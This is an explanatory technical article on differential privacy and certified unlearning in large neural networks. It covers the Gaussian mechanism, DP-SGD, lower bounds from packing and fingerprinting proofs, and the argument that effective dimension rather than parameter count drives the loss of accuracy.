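# Differential privacy, parameter count and the limits of certified unlearning in large neural networks

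## What differential privacy and certified unlearning promise, and where parameter count enters

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing the results of a computation on personal data without exposing any one person's record. An algorithm meets the standard by adding enough random noise that someone who sees the output can barely tell whether a given record was in the data. Certified unlearning uses the same kind of noise to handle requests to delete training data from a machine-learning model. The model's owner alters the trained model and proves that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without the deleted data.

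Both techniques become harder to use on large neural networks. The standard methods add noise to every parameter, the adjustable weights set during training, and a network may have billions of them. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) lists this "curse of dimensionality" among the limits of its own method. The problem is often summarised as guarantees weakening as models grow, which is literally false for the most common kind of noise, although something close to it is true. The difference matters to researchers' disputes over whether the difficulty is unavoidable, whether parameter count determines how severe it is, and whether unlearning has to face it at all.

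### Hiding one record

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as a data holder's promise to each person in a dataset that the use of their record will not affect them, whatever else anyone knows. The promise does not cover the effects of findings about people in general. If a medical database reveals that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may rise, but it would have risen whether or not that smoker was in the database.

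Publishing only totals does not guarantee privacy. Dwork and Roth imagine an analyst who asks how many people in a database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. The difference between the two answers shows whether X carries the trait. Adding random noise to both answers makes that difference unreliable.

The formal definition compares what an algorithm does on two datasets, x and x′, that differ in a single record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

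Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, the presence of one record can make an outcome about 10% more likely; at ε = 1, about 2.7 times as likely; at ε = 10, about 22,000 times as likely, which is a very weak limit. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds this limit. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as the release of the whole dataset, and explains why it must be tiny. For example, a mechanism that half the time prints the full record of one randomly chosen person out of n satisfies the definition with δ = 1/(2n), but it is clearly not private.

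A differential privacy guarantee still holds after any further processing of the output that doesn't go back to the data. Researchers call this post-processing. Dwork and Roth also stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm. Many algorithms can satisfy it at the same ε for the same task, some far more accurately than others, so a large loss of accuracy in one algorithm is not necessarily inherent to differential privacy.

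### Noise, sensitivity and clipping

The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one record on the answer. The global sensitivity Δ of a computation f is the largest distance between f(x) and f(x′) over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record. If f is the average over n people of some quantity between 0 and 1, changing one person's value moves the average by at most 1/n, so Δ = 1/n.

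The Gaussian mechanism computes f(x), a vector with d coordinates, and adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the classical rule for choosing σ:

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.84. The classical proof covers values of ε up to about 1 and requires somewhat more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang derived the exact condition that σ must satisfy, and in their experiments using it reduced the noise variance by at least a third. Solving it for the same inputs gives a σ of about 3.73. This reduces σ by the same constant factor for small and large networks.

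Training a neural network is harder to protect than taking an average. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) add noise during training. They rejected adding it only once, to the finished weights, because there is generally no useful, tight bound on how far one record can move those weights, and noise scaled to the worst case would destroy the model's usefulness.

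Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats one step many times. The program draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, the direction in parameter space along which the model's error on that example rises fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, DP-SGD, changes the step in two places. Before averaging, it clips each example's gradient g to a maximum length C, replacing g with

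g / max(1, ‖g‖/C),

so that a gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and a shorter one stays as it is. It then adds the clipped gradients together, adds normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divides by the batch size L. Adding or removing one example can now change the sum by at most C, and this is the sensitivity bound that the finished weights lacked.

Clipping can harm training even without the added noise. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) contains a toy problem with three training examples in which a threshold of 1 clips every gradient at the best solution. The clipped gradients average 1/3 instead of cancelling out, so training drifts away from that solution. According to the same paper, DP-SGD often works well in practice even with a small threshold.

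Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so a proof has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, a noise level σ of 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier accounting method gave an ε of about 9.34, while their new method, the moments accountant, gave about 1.26 for the same run and the same noise. A published ε is therefore an upper bound on what an output can reveal, and better mathematics may lower it later without any change to the model.

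### From one record to many

A guarantee for one record also covers groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. Vadhan's proof changes the dataset one record at a time, and each change multiplies the probability bound by e^ε and adds another δ. After k changes, the guarantee is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one record, a group of three gets ε = 3 and a δ of about 0.0006. For a group of nine, δ is about 0.73. For a group of ten, δ exceeds 1, and the guarantee gives no protection because any algorithm satisfies the inequality when δ is at least 1.

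The alternative is to set the noise for a group from the start. If one record can move the output by at most Δ, then k records can move it by at most kΔ, and the Gaussian rule requires k times the noise. Protecting 5,000 records at once, at the settings above, requires a σ of about 24,200 instead of 4.84. This matters for unlearning because deletions can be large. In their main experiments, Koloskova and colleagues delete a random tenth of the data, or thousands of images.

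### What certified unlearning guarantees

Developers may need to remove data from a trained model for legal or practical reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to erasure, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) cites similar laws or proposals in California, Canada and Australia. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) adds that a training set may turn out to contain copyrighted material or poisoned examples that corrupt the model.

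Deleting records from storage does not remove their effect on the model's weights. The straightforward remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set, the data that nobody has asked to delete. The forget set, the deleted data, cannot influence the new model because the model never trained on it. Researchers compare every other method against retraining, but retraining a large network for each request costs too much. Huang and Canonne also point out that a company that intends to retrain must keep its whole training set for as long as requests may arrive, and stored data can leak.

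Certified unlearning accepts a close imitation of retraining, with a proof of how close it is. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm, which starts from the trained model A(D). U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if there is a reference procedure Ā, working only from the retain set, such that for every set S of possible weights

Pr(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Ā(D∖F) ∈ S) + δ,

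and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The comparison is between probability distributions and not between two finished models for a reason that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, spell out: training twice with different random seeds gives different weights each time, even on the same data. With ε and δ both at zero the two distributions coincide, and the definition, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes, reduces to exact unlearning. Retraining achieves that. Everything with a positive ε or δ is approximate.

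Definitions differ in their choice of reference procedure, Ā. Some early ones set Ā equal to A, so the unlearned model has to resemble a plainly retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues, like Heinzler and colleagues, mostly use a different reference, which retrains on the retain set and then runs the result through the same unlearning algorithm, noise included, with an empty deletion request. It is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run it. The certified model therefore resembles a retrained model that has also been through the noise, and that model can perform poorly. Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the certificate covers indistinguishability, not usefulness. For example, an unlearning algorithm that threw the model away and returned random weights would pass with ε = 0.

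The certificate also covers only the information the model gained by training on the deleted examples, not what it can infer about them from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of simple shapes. If two circles are deleted, a retrained model still recognises circles almost as well because many others remain, so a correctly unlearned model still recognises the deleted ones. By contrast, if a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", a model predicts that label only if it has memorized the example. After unlearning, it should predict the label no more often than a retrained model would.

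Certified unlearning resembles differential privacy. If a model was trained with differential privacy, deleting one record requires no change to the model, because its distribution was already nearly the same with and without that record. Group privacy extends this to the deletion of a few records. Heinzler and colleagues call such methods passive. These methods also avoid releasing a second model, so nobody can compare the versions before and after deletion to work out what was in the forget set. Active methods respond to a deletion request by moving the model towards the one that retraining would have produced, then adding noise to cover the remaining gap. Noisy fine-tuning, the method of Koloskova and colleagues, combines these two operations by taking clipped, noisy gradient steps on the retain set.

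Differential privacy has to hold between every pair of neighbouring datasets, while unlearning compares two procedures that share the same retain set. Heinzler and colleagues use this difference to argue for less noise.

### Where the number of parameters enters

The rule for σ depends on Δ, ε and δ but not on the dimension d, so a Gaussian mechanism with σ = 4.84 and sensitivity 1 gives the same guarantee for a vector of ten coordinates as for one of ten billion.

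For a fixed distance D between f(x) and f(x′), a larger output doesn't make the two easier to tell apart, even though it gives an observer more numbers to examine. Normal noise of equal size in every coordinate is the same in all directions, so one can rotate the axes until the whole difference between f(x) and f(x′) lies along a single axis. Along every other axis the two distributions are identical, so an observer learns nothing from them. Balle and Wang express this through the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities at the observed output. For the Gaussian mechanism, the loss is normally distributed with mean D²/(2σ²) and variance D²/σ², so its distribution depends only on the ratio D/σ.

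The independence from d comes from this choice of noise and sensitivity measure. With Laplace noise, another standard choice, the privacy guarantee depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. For a vector of ordinary length 1, the absolute values of the coordinates can add up to as much as √d. If gradients are clipped by ordinary length and the Laplace noise has a fixed scale, the worst-case ε therefore grows with √d. *Lap2* (2026) revisits this version of DP-SGD for high-dimensional models.

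With Gaussian noise, the parameter count d matters through its effect on accuracy. Each coordinate of the noise has an average square of σ², so the squared length of the noise vector averages d·σ², and its length is close to σ√d. Clipping limits each gradient to length C regardless of d, so the noise grows relative to the gradient as the network gets larger. *Geometry of Sensitivity* (2023) treats noise on the scale of √d as unavoidable under standard clipping by length.

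The table gives the results for ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and sensitivity 1. The two smaller networks match ones used in unlearning experiments on handwritten digits. Koloskova and colleagues used a network with about 4,000 parameters, and Dolgova and Stich used one with 4.36 million.

| Parameters (d) | Length of the noise, σ√d | Length after averaging over 60,000 records | ε needed to hold the length at 306 |
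|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 306 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 4.36 million | 10,100 | 0.17 | at least 23 |
| 1 billion | 153,000 | 2.6 | at least 5,300 |

The claim that guarantees weaken with size can therefore mean two things. If ε stays at 1, the protection is the same at every size but the model gets noisier, with noise 500 times as long at a billion parameters as at 4,000. If the noise is instead kept at its old length, as a rough stand-in for keeping accuracy, σ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d and ε rises. The last column shows the resulting ε. By the classical rule ε would grow with √d, but that rule fails once ε is much above 1. Balle and Wang proved that for large ε, at any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε). This means ε must be at least Δ²/(2σ²), which grows in proportion to d. An ε of 23 allows a ratio of nearly ten billion between the two probabilities, so the guarantee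 still holds formally but offers practically no protection.

More data reduces the noise. If the program publishes the average of n clipped gradients instead of a single one, each record can change the result by only 1/n as much, and the noise shrinks by the same factor. The average can still be as long as C if the gradients point the same way. Its noise has length σ√d/n, so the second column of the table also gives the number of records at which noise and signal are equally long: about 306 at 4,000 parameters, about 10,100 at 4.36 million, and about 153,000 at a billion. A network with a hundred times as many parameters needs ten times as many records to keep the same ratio of noise to signal. *Geometry of Sensitivity* reaches the same threshold, concluding that when n is far below √d, nobody can average out the noise or learn anything meaningful from the release.

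In DP-SGD the relevant n is the batch size. If the dataset in the run that Abadi and colleagues certified at ε = 1.26 has 60,000 records, each batch has 600. For a network of 4.36 million parameters, the noise in a single step is then about 14 times as long as the longest possible signal. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction at each step. Over 10,000 steps its total length grows only a hundredfold, while a gradient that kept the same direction would add up ten-thousandfold. Real gradients neither keep exactly the same direction nor change direction completely at random, but repetition is a large part of why private training works.

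Neither source helps as much in certifying that data has been deleted from a finished network. Output perturbation, the simplest method that Koloskova and colleagues consider, clips the whole weight vector to a length C₀ and adds Gaussian noise. Two clipped weight vectors can be as far apart as 2C₀, and nobody can show that one record moves the weights of a general network by less, so the sensitivity is 2C₀ however large the dataset. At the settings above, even the network of 4,000 parameters receives noise about 600 times as long as its clipped weight vector. Noisy fine-tuning spreads the noise over smaller steps, but only a small number of them, fewer than a hundred in the experiments of Koloskova and colleagues. Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to the same quantity, σ√d. They argue that in a network with millions of parameters, the noise in each step overwhelms the clipped update.

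The length of the noise is only a rough guide to how much it harms the model. A model's error may barely change along most directions in parameter space, in which case most of the noise is harmless and d overstates the problem. The calculation also covers only the Gaussian mechanism, and a better algorithm might meet the same definition with less loss of accuracy. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, a proof that covers every algorithm.

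## The view that the cost of dimension cannot be avoided

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that for the hardest problems in a broad class of training problems, the error caused by privacy grows with the number of parameters under every differentially private algorithm. A form of noisy gradient descent comes close to the smallest error possible. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, give these results as one of two reasons researchers came to expect large models to do worse under privacy. The other is the observation that in large models the noise vector is usually much longer than the gradient.

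### The bounds for convex problems

A program searches for the values of d parameters that give the lowest average loss over n records, where the loss measures the model's error on one record. Bassily and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. They also assume that its slope never exceeds a limit G (the Lipschitz condition) and that the parameters stay inside a convex region of diameter R. Like clipping in DP-SGD, the slope limit caps one record's influence on the parameters.

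The excess risk is the difference between the average loss of the private model and the lowest average loss available in the region. It can never exceed G·R, because the loss cannot change by more than that across the region. With G·R set to 1, the excess risk is a fraction of the largest possible difference in loss. Up to constant factors, the smallest excess risk that a private algorithm can guarantee is

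- d / (nε) under pure differential privacy, where δ = 0;
- √(d · log(1/δ)) / (nε) under approximate differential privacy, where δ is positive but tiny.

When a formula gives a value above 1, the bound is capped at a constant, and no private algorithm can be guaranteed to do much better than a point chosen without looking at the data.

Known algorithms achieve these lower bounds. For pure differential privacy, Bassily and colleagues reached d/(nε) by drawing the parameters at random from the region, with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises. For approximate differential privacy, they used noisy gradient descent with one random record per step, and moved the parameters back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step took them outside it. After n² steps, the excess risk is √d/(nε) times some logarithmic factors. Their lower bound was √d/(nε), without the factor for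 δ. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) supplied the tools for adding that factor, and later algorithms removed the extra logarithms from the upper bound, as *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* (Liu and Lu, 2022) recounts. Another private algorithm could therefore improve on noisy gradient descent only by a constant factor on the worst problems of this class.

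An easier loss function reduces the minimum error, but that error still depends on d. If the loss curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues for approximate differential privacy falls from √d/(nε) to its square, d/(n²ε²).

Without privacy, the number of parameters drops out. Standard methods such as stochastic gradient descent then achieve "dimension-free" rates, as *Random tilts to find stationary points in stochastic convex optimization* (2026) notes, which depend only on the slope limit and the size of the region. The contrast is clearest when the records are a random sample and the loss concerns new data from the same source. For that case Li and colleagues give the tight private bound, again with G·R = 1, as

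1/√n + √(d · log(1/δ)) / (nε).

The first term is the usual error from learning from a sample. The second is the error added by privacy, and only this term contains d.

Private algorithms also need more computing time. In *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, Menart and Nikolov (2025) proved lower bounds on the number of gradients a private optimizer must compute. These bounds grow with the dimension in a way that the bounds for non-private optimizers do not.

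### The packing proof

Both lower bounds come from the simpler task of publishing an average privately. Bassily and colleagues take records that are vectors of length 1 with every coordinate equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. The parameter vector θ has to stay inside a ball of radius 1, and its loss on a record x is −⟨θ, x⟩, which is low when θ points the same way as x. The best θ therefore points in the direction of the average record. An algorithm with low excess risk has to find that direction, and from it one can recover the average. So if no private algorithm can publish the average accurately, none can achieve low excess risk.

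For pure differential privacy, the proof is a packing argument. The possible records include 2^(d/2) that lie at least 1/8 from one another. Copying each of these records n times gives a dataset whose average is the record itself. The proof assumes that a private algorithm, given any of these datasets, publishes an average that is accurate to within 1/16 at least half the time.

Any two of the datasets differ in all n records. Swapping one record changes the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so swapping all n changes it by at most e^(εn). Run on the first dataset, the algorithm must therefore land within 1/16 of the record that belongs to any other dataset with a probability of at least ½·e^(−εn). These target zones do not overlap, because their centres are at least 1/8 apart, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

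2^(d/2) · ½ · e^(−εn) ≤ 1.

This means n must be at least about 0.35·d/ε. With a thousand coordinates and ε = 1, an algorithm of the required accuracy needs at least 346 records. With fewer records, the algorithm's output distributions on different datasets are too similar for each to make a different answer likely, because there are too many answers.

Bassily and colleagues extend the same argument to larger datasets by keeping d/(20ε) informative records and filling the rest with pairs of opposite records that cancel out. These pairs dilute the informative records, so the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion, to d/(320·εn).

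The proof fails at the usual positive values of δ because it swaps every record in the dataset, and the guarantee does not hold over that many swaps. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, even the tighter group-privacy formula that Steinke and Ullman use gives no protection to a group of 13. Approximate differential privacy therefore needs an argument that removes only one person.

### The fingerprinting proof

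*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) proves a lower bound on the number of people whose data a private algorithm needs for a simple task. Given a database of people with d yes/no attributes each, the algorithm must publish the share of people with a "yes" for every attribute, with an error of at most 1/3. Without privacy, a random sample of order log d people is enough to estimate all the shares in the population. Approximate differential privacy raises this to order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a billion attributes, log d is about 21 and √d is about 31,600.

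The proof uses fingerprinting codes, which were developed to combat software piracy. A distributor hides a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each copy of a program. Pirates who compare their copies can find and alter the bits that differ, but they cannot detect hidden bits that are the same in all their copies, so they leave those unchanged. A fingerprinting code consists of a set of codewords and a tracing procedure that examines the pirated copy, identifies at least one of the pirates, and almost never accuses an innocent user. The best codes for n users need codewords of about n² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors.

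1. Give each of the n people a codeword as their record, so that its d bits are their yes/no attributes.
2. Run the private algorithm and round every published share to 0 or 1. In a column where everyone has a 1, the true share is 1, so an accurate algorithm publishes at least 2/3, which rounds to 1. Columns of zeros round to 0 in the same way. The rounded answers are therefore a string that the n people could have produced as pirates.
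3. Hand this string to the tracer. If the algorithm is accurate two-thirds of the time and the tracer rarely fails, the tracer accuses somebody with a probability of at least 1/3. At least one person must then face accusation with a probability of 1/(3n) or more.
4. Replace that person's record with a blank and run everything again. The person is now innocent, so the tracer may accuse them only with a probability far below 1/n. Differential privacy, however, allows the probability to fall only by a factor of about e^ε, give or take δ. With ε near 1 and δ far below 1/n, the two requirements contradict each other.

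No private algorithm can therefore be accurate with data from n people if a fingerprinting code with codewords of length d exists for that many people. Such codes exist whenever d is larger than about n², so an accurate private algorithm needs data from more than about √d people.

The square root is easier to understand from a version of the argument that gives each person a score. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) states the general principle that a lower bound follows whenever accuracy forces the total score to be large while differential privacy keeps each person's contribution small. In the example, the score measures how strongly a person's attributes correlate with the published shares, after subtracting the true population share from both. A person outside the database scores about zero on average, with random fluctuations of up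 to about √d. If the population shares vary widely from column to column, any accurate answer must correlate with the data used to produce it, and the contributors' scores add up to something of order d, or d/n per person. Each column reveals very little about anyone, but a contributor's expected score grows in proportion to d, while the random fluctuations grow only as √d. When n is well below √d, d/n is much larger than √d and the contributors can be distinguished from people outside the database.

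The hard databases are less artificial than they seem in the piracy story. Bun and colleagues show that √d people are still necessary when the records are independent random draws and every attribute is independent of the others, provided the algorithm must work for any set of population shares. They also report that later researchers recognised the attack in their proof as a close relative of attacks on published genetic data, which use aggregate statistics to work out whether a particular person took part in a study.

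The factor for δ comes from a trick by Steinke and Ullman. Any private algorithm for n rows can also run on a database of n/k rows if one first copies each row k times. Each person then accounts for k rows, and group privacy keeps the guarantee meaningful as long as k is at most about log(1/δ)/ε. The fingerprinting argument now applies to n/k people instead of n, which strengthens the bound by a factor of k, but the tracer has to be more reliable, which weakens it by a factor of √k at ε = 1. The net gain is a factor of √log(1/δ), or about 3.7 at δ = 0.000001.

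Researchers are still extending both techniques. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) uses them to prove the first polynomial lower bound for private least-squares regression in which each parameter must stay within a fixed interval. The bound depends on d in the same way as an upper bound by Bassily and colleagues. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) uses packing for data with occasional extreme values.

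### Problems without a boundary

The hard example of Bassily and colleagues depends on confining the weights to a fixed region. Its loss is linear, so it keeps decreasing in one direction and has no minimum without a boundary. Ordinary training has no such boundary, so the error that grows with dimension might not arise there.

Liu and Lu closed this gap in two ways. Their first method keeps the original loss ℓ inside the region and extends it outwards. At a point θ outside the region, the new loss is the smallest value of ℓ(y) + G·‖θ − y‖ over all points y inside. The new loss is still convex, and its slope never exceeds G. If a private algorithm returns a point outside the region, moving it to the nearest point inside does not raise the loss, and the result is still private because the move is post-processing. A good algorithm for the unbounded problem would therefore give a good algorithm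 for the bounded one, which the earlier lower bound rules out. Applied to the linear loss, this argument gives a lower bound of d/(nε) for pure differential privacy.

For approximate differential privacy, Liu and Lu use a different loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters and the record's coordinates. This loss has a minimum even when the parameters are unbounded, but it complicates the fingerprinting proof. If half the people have a 0 in some column and half have a 1, every parameter value between 0 and 1 gives the same average loss, so an algorithm can misestimate the share of 1s badly without increasing its loss. The proof therefore needs columns with a clear majority of 0s or 1s, and Liu and Lu showed that the existing fingerprinting codes have enough of them. The resulting lower bound is again √(d · log(1/δ))/(nε). It does not cover every loss. For generalized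 linear models, in which each record affects the loss only through one weighted sum of the parameters, the error that privacy adds in the unbounded problem depends on the rank of the data instead of d.

### Records against the square root of parameters

Take a million records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, and ignore constant factors. At a billion parameters the bound for approximate differential privacy is about 0.12, or 12% of the largest possible difference in loss. It passes 1 at about 70 billion parameters. (This δ is at the edge of what the theorems cover, since they require it to be well below 1/n. A δ of 0.00000001 raises the figure at a billion parameters only to 0.14.)

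These numbers are for a fixed dataset and a growing model. The next table compares this case with one where the dataset grows in proportion to the model, with δ = 1/n throughout.

| Parameters (d) | Bound with 1 million records | Bound with 1 record per 1,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 100 billion | above 1 | 0.014 |

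In the last column the bound falls as the model grows, because the number of records, n, increases tenfold from row to row while √d increases about threefold. So the lower bounds do not imply that larger models must do worse under privacy unless n grows more slowly than √d. Comparing the length of Gaussian noise with that of a gradient gave the same √d rate for a single mechanism, but the lower bound holds for all mechanisms.

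Even when the privacy term stays level, it can be much larger than the sampling term, 1/√n. With a million records, the sampling term is 0.001, and at a billion parameters the privacy term is more than a hundred times as large. It drops below the sampling term only when n exceeds d · log(1/δ)/ε², which is about 24 billion records for a billion parameters. In the worst case, private training starts to be useful when n is somewhat above √d, but privacy remains the main source of error until n is somewhat above d.

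The value of n also depends on what counts as one record, which is a choice about whom the guarantee protects. Suppose the million records are documents by 10,000 authors, with a hundred each. A guarantee for single documents has n = 1,000,000 and a bound of 0.12 at a billion parameters. If the guarantee has to hide everything an author wrote, n is 10,000, the formula gives roughly 10, and no algorithm can guarantee anything useful in the worst case. Splitting every document into ten passages and protecting each passage separately lowers the bound to about 0.013, but gives little protection to a fact that an author repeats in many passages. Two developers who train the same network on the same text and report the same ε could therefore have bounds that differ by a factor of several hundred.

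### How far the bounds reach

The figures above leave out constants that can be large, so they are not forecasts, even for convex problems. In the packing proof, the formula d/(nε) equals 1 when n = d/ε, but the proof guarantees only that the error at that point is at least 1/320. The constants change the size of the error bound but not how it grows with d, so they weaken any particular figure more than they weaken the argument.

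A more serious limit is that the theorems concern worst cases: for every private algorithm, there is some dataset on which it does badly. In the datasets that the proofs construct, all d coordinates matter equally and no coordinate helps to predict another. Bun and colleagues extend their result to other sets of statistical questions, provided that the set contains d questions for which every pattern of yes/no answers belongs to some possible record. A neural network can have a billion parameters even if its training data has nowhere near that variety. For example, two weights that always move together count as two parameters, but only one independent direction can be learned from the data.

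Neural networks also have non-convex training objectives. The lower bounds still hold for a class that allows non-convex problems, because it includes the hard convex examples. But a lower bound for a class need not hold for every member, and nobody has derived from these theorems a minimum drop in accuracy for a particular network on a particular real dataset. The theorems concern differentially private algorithms, so they do not automatically apply to unlearning, which is defined differently and needs its own lower bounds.

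The bounds also depend on the starting point. They scale with G·R, and in the unbounded problem R is the distance from the initial parameters to the best ones. If training on public data brings the parameters ten times closer to the best ones before private training begins, the bound is ten times smaller at the same d. This may partly explain why private fine-tuning can work in models that look far too large for it. Li and colleagues cite language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which other researchers fine-tuned at an ε between 2 and 6 with results close to non-private training. They conclude that these results only appear to conflict with the lower bounds, and their own explanation is that the gradients in fine-tuning lie mostly along a few directions.

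## The view that effective dimension matters, not parameter count

A private model can contain a lot of noise and still predict well if most of the noise lies in directions that barely affect its loss. Researchers who consider parameter count the wrong measure replace it with an effective dimension, the number of directions in parameter space along which gradients are large. If that number is a few hundred, they expect privacy to reduce accuracy about as much as it would in a model with a few hundred parameters, even if the network has a billion. They have proved versions of this for linear models and some other convex problems. For neural networks, the support so far consists of measurements and of theorems about simplified networks.

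### Noise in a linear prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results, written ⟨θ, x⟩. Suppose a Gaussian mechanism adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to each of the d weights. The prediction on x then changes by a weighted sum of those draws, which is normally distributed with standard deviation σ·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For a given ‖x‖, this standard deviation does not depend on d. The noise vector has length about σ√d, but only its component along x affects the prediction, and that component is typically about σ for any d.

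When the program averages over 60,000 records at ε = 1, as in the earlier table of noise lengths, σ is about 0.00008. At a billion parameters the noise vector has length 2.6, but it moves the prediction on an input of length 1 by only about 0.00008, the same as with 4,000 parameters. For any loss that is close to quadratic around the trained weights, the noise raises the loss on average by σ²/2 times the sum of its curvatures along all d directions, and flat directions add nothing to that sum.

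The argument holds only if the input norm ‖x‖ stays fixed as d grows. If every new feature has a typical size of 1, ‖x‖ grows as √d, and the error grows with it. Rescaling the inputs to norm 1 helps only if good predictions do not then require much larger weights.

Accurate predictions also do not imply accurate weights. For linear regression, *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) gives a lower bound on DP-SGD's error in estimating the weights, and the part of the bound due to noise increases with the dimension d. The dimension therefore matters to a medical researcher who wants to estimate how strongly each gene affects a disease, but it may not matter to one who only wants to predict the disease.

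### Generalized linear models

In generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the loss on a record with feature vector x depends on the weights θ only through the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. The gradient on that record is therefore a multiple of x, and all gradients lie in the span of the feature vectors. The dimension of that span is the rank r of the data, which cannot exceed the number of records n or the number of parameters d. Noise orthogonal to the span does not change any prediction on the training data.

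Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, turned this observation into a bound for noisy gradient descent with no limit on the size of the weights. Their proof follows the distance from the current weights θₜ to the best weights θ*, but counts only the part of that distance inside the span. With step size η, gradient gₜ and slope limit G, one step changes the average squared distance by at most

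−2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ + η²(G² + rσ²).

The standard proof counts the whole distance and has dσ² where this one has rσ². Because the loss is convex, ⟨gₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ is at least as large as the current excess loss. Adding up T steps and choosing the best step size gives an excess risk of at most ‖θ*‖·√((G² + rσ²)/T). Privacy over T steps requires σ² = 2G²T·log(1/δ)/(nε)², so T cancels out of the noise term. After n²ε² steps from a start at zero, the result is

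excess risk ≤ G·‖θ*‖·√(1 + 2r·log(1/δ)) / (nε).

With a million records, ε = 1, δ = 0.000001 and G·‖θ*‖ = 1, the bound is about 0.00005 for data of rank r = 100. If every record adds a new direction, r is a million and the bound is about 0.005, however many parameters the model has. Replacing r with a parameter count of one billion gives 0.17.

The error added by privacy still depends on the rank r. Song and colleagues used fingerprinting codes to prove that, up to the factor for δ, no private algorithm can improve on this dependence in the worst case. *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (Arora, Bassily and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error stops growing once r exceeds nε. When the best weights have length 1, the optimal error added by privacy is the smaller of √r/(nε) and 1/√(nε).

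They also covered smooth losses such as the squared error, whose slope grows without limit as a prediction moves away from the label. For these losses, privacy adds at most about the smaller of √d/(nε) and 1/(nε)^(2/3). The two are equal when d is about (nε)^(2/3), which is 10,000 parameters for a million records at ε = 1. Below that size the √d term applies, and above it extra parameters do not increase the bound. For larger models, one of their algorithms randomly compresses the feature vectors to a lower dimension before training. A lower bound matches these rates except in how they depend on the length of the best weight vector.

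The table compares the rates for a million records, a billion parameters and ε = 1. It leaves out constants and the factor for δ, and sets the length of the best weights to 1.

| Problem | Error added by privacy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss with limited slope | √d/(nε) | 0.03 |
| Generalized linear model, limited slope, rank 1 million | 1/√(nε) | 0.001 |
| Generalized linear model, smooth loss | 1/(nε)^(2/3) | 0.0001 |
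| Generalized linear model, limited slope, rank 100 | √r/(nε) | 0.00001 |

In the last three rows, privacy adds no more than the sampling error of 0.001.

### Why a boundary brings the dimension back

The lower bound of √d/(nε) by Bassily and colleagues seems to contradict these results, because its loss, −⟨θ, x⟩, is a generalized linear model whose gradients have rank at most n. The bound still holds when d is far larger than n because the weights have to stay inside a ball.

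Liu and Lu point to the step that moves the weight vector back into the ball when it leaves. Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 1 and the noise at right angles to it has length 2.6. That noise is harmless without a boundary, but if the weights must stay in a ball of radius 1, the algorithm has to shrink the whole vector from length 2.8 to 1, which cuts the useful part to 0.36. With a hundred times as many parameters, the noise has length 26 and the useful part falls to 0.04.

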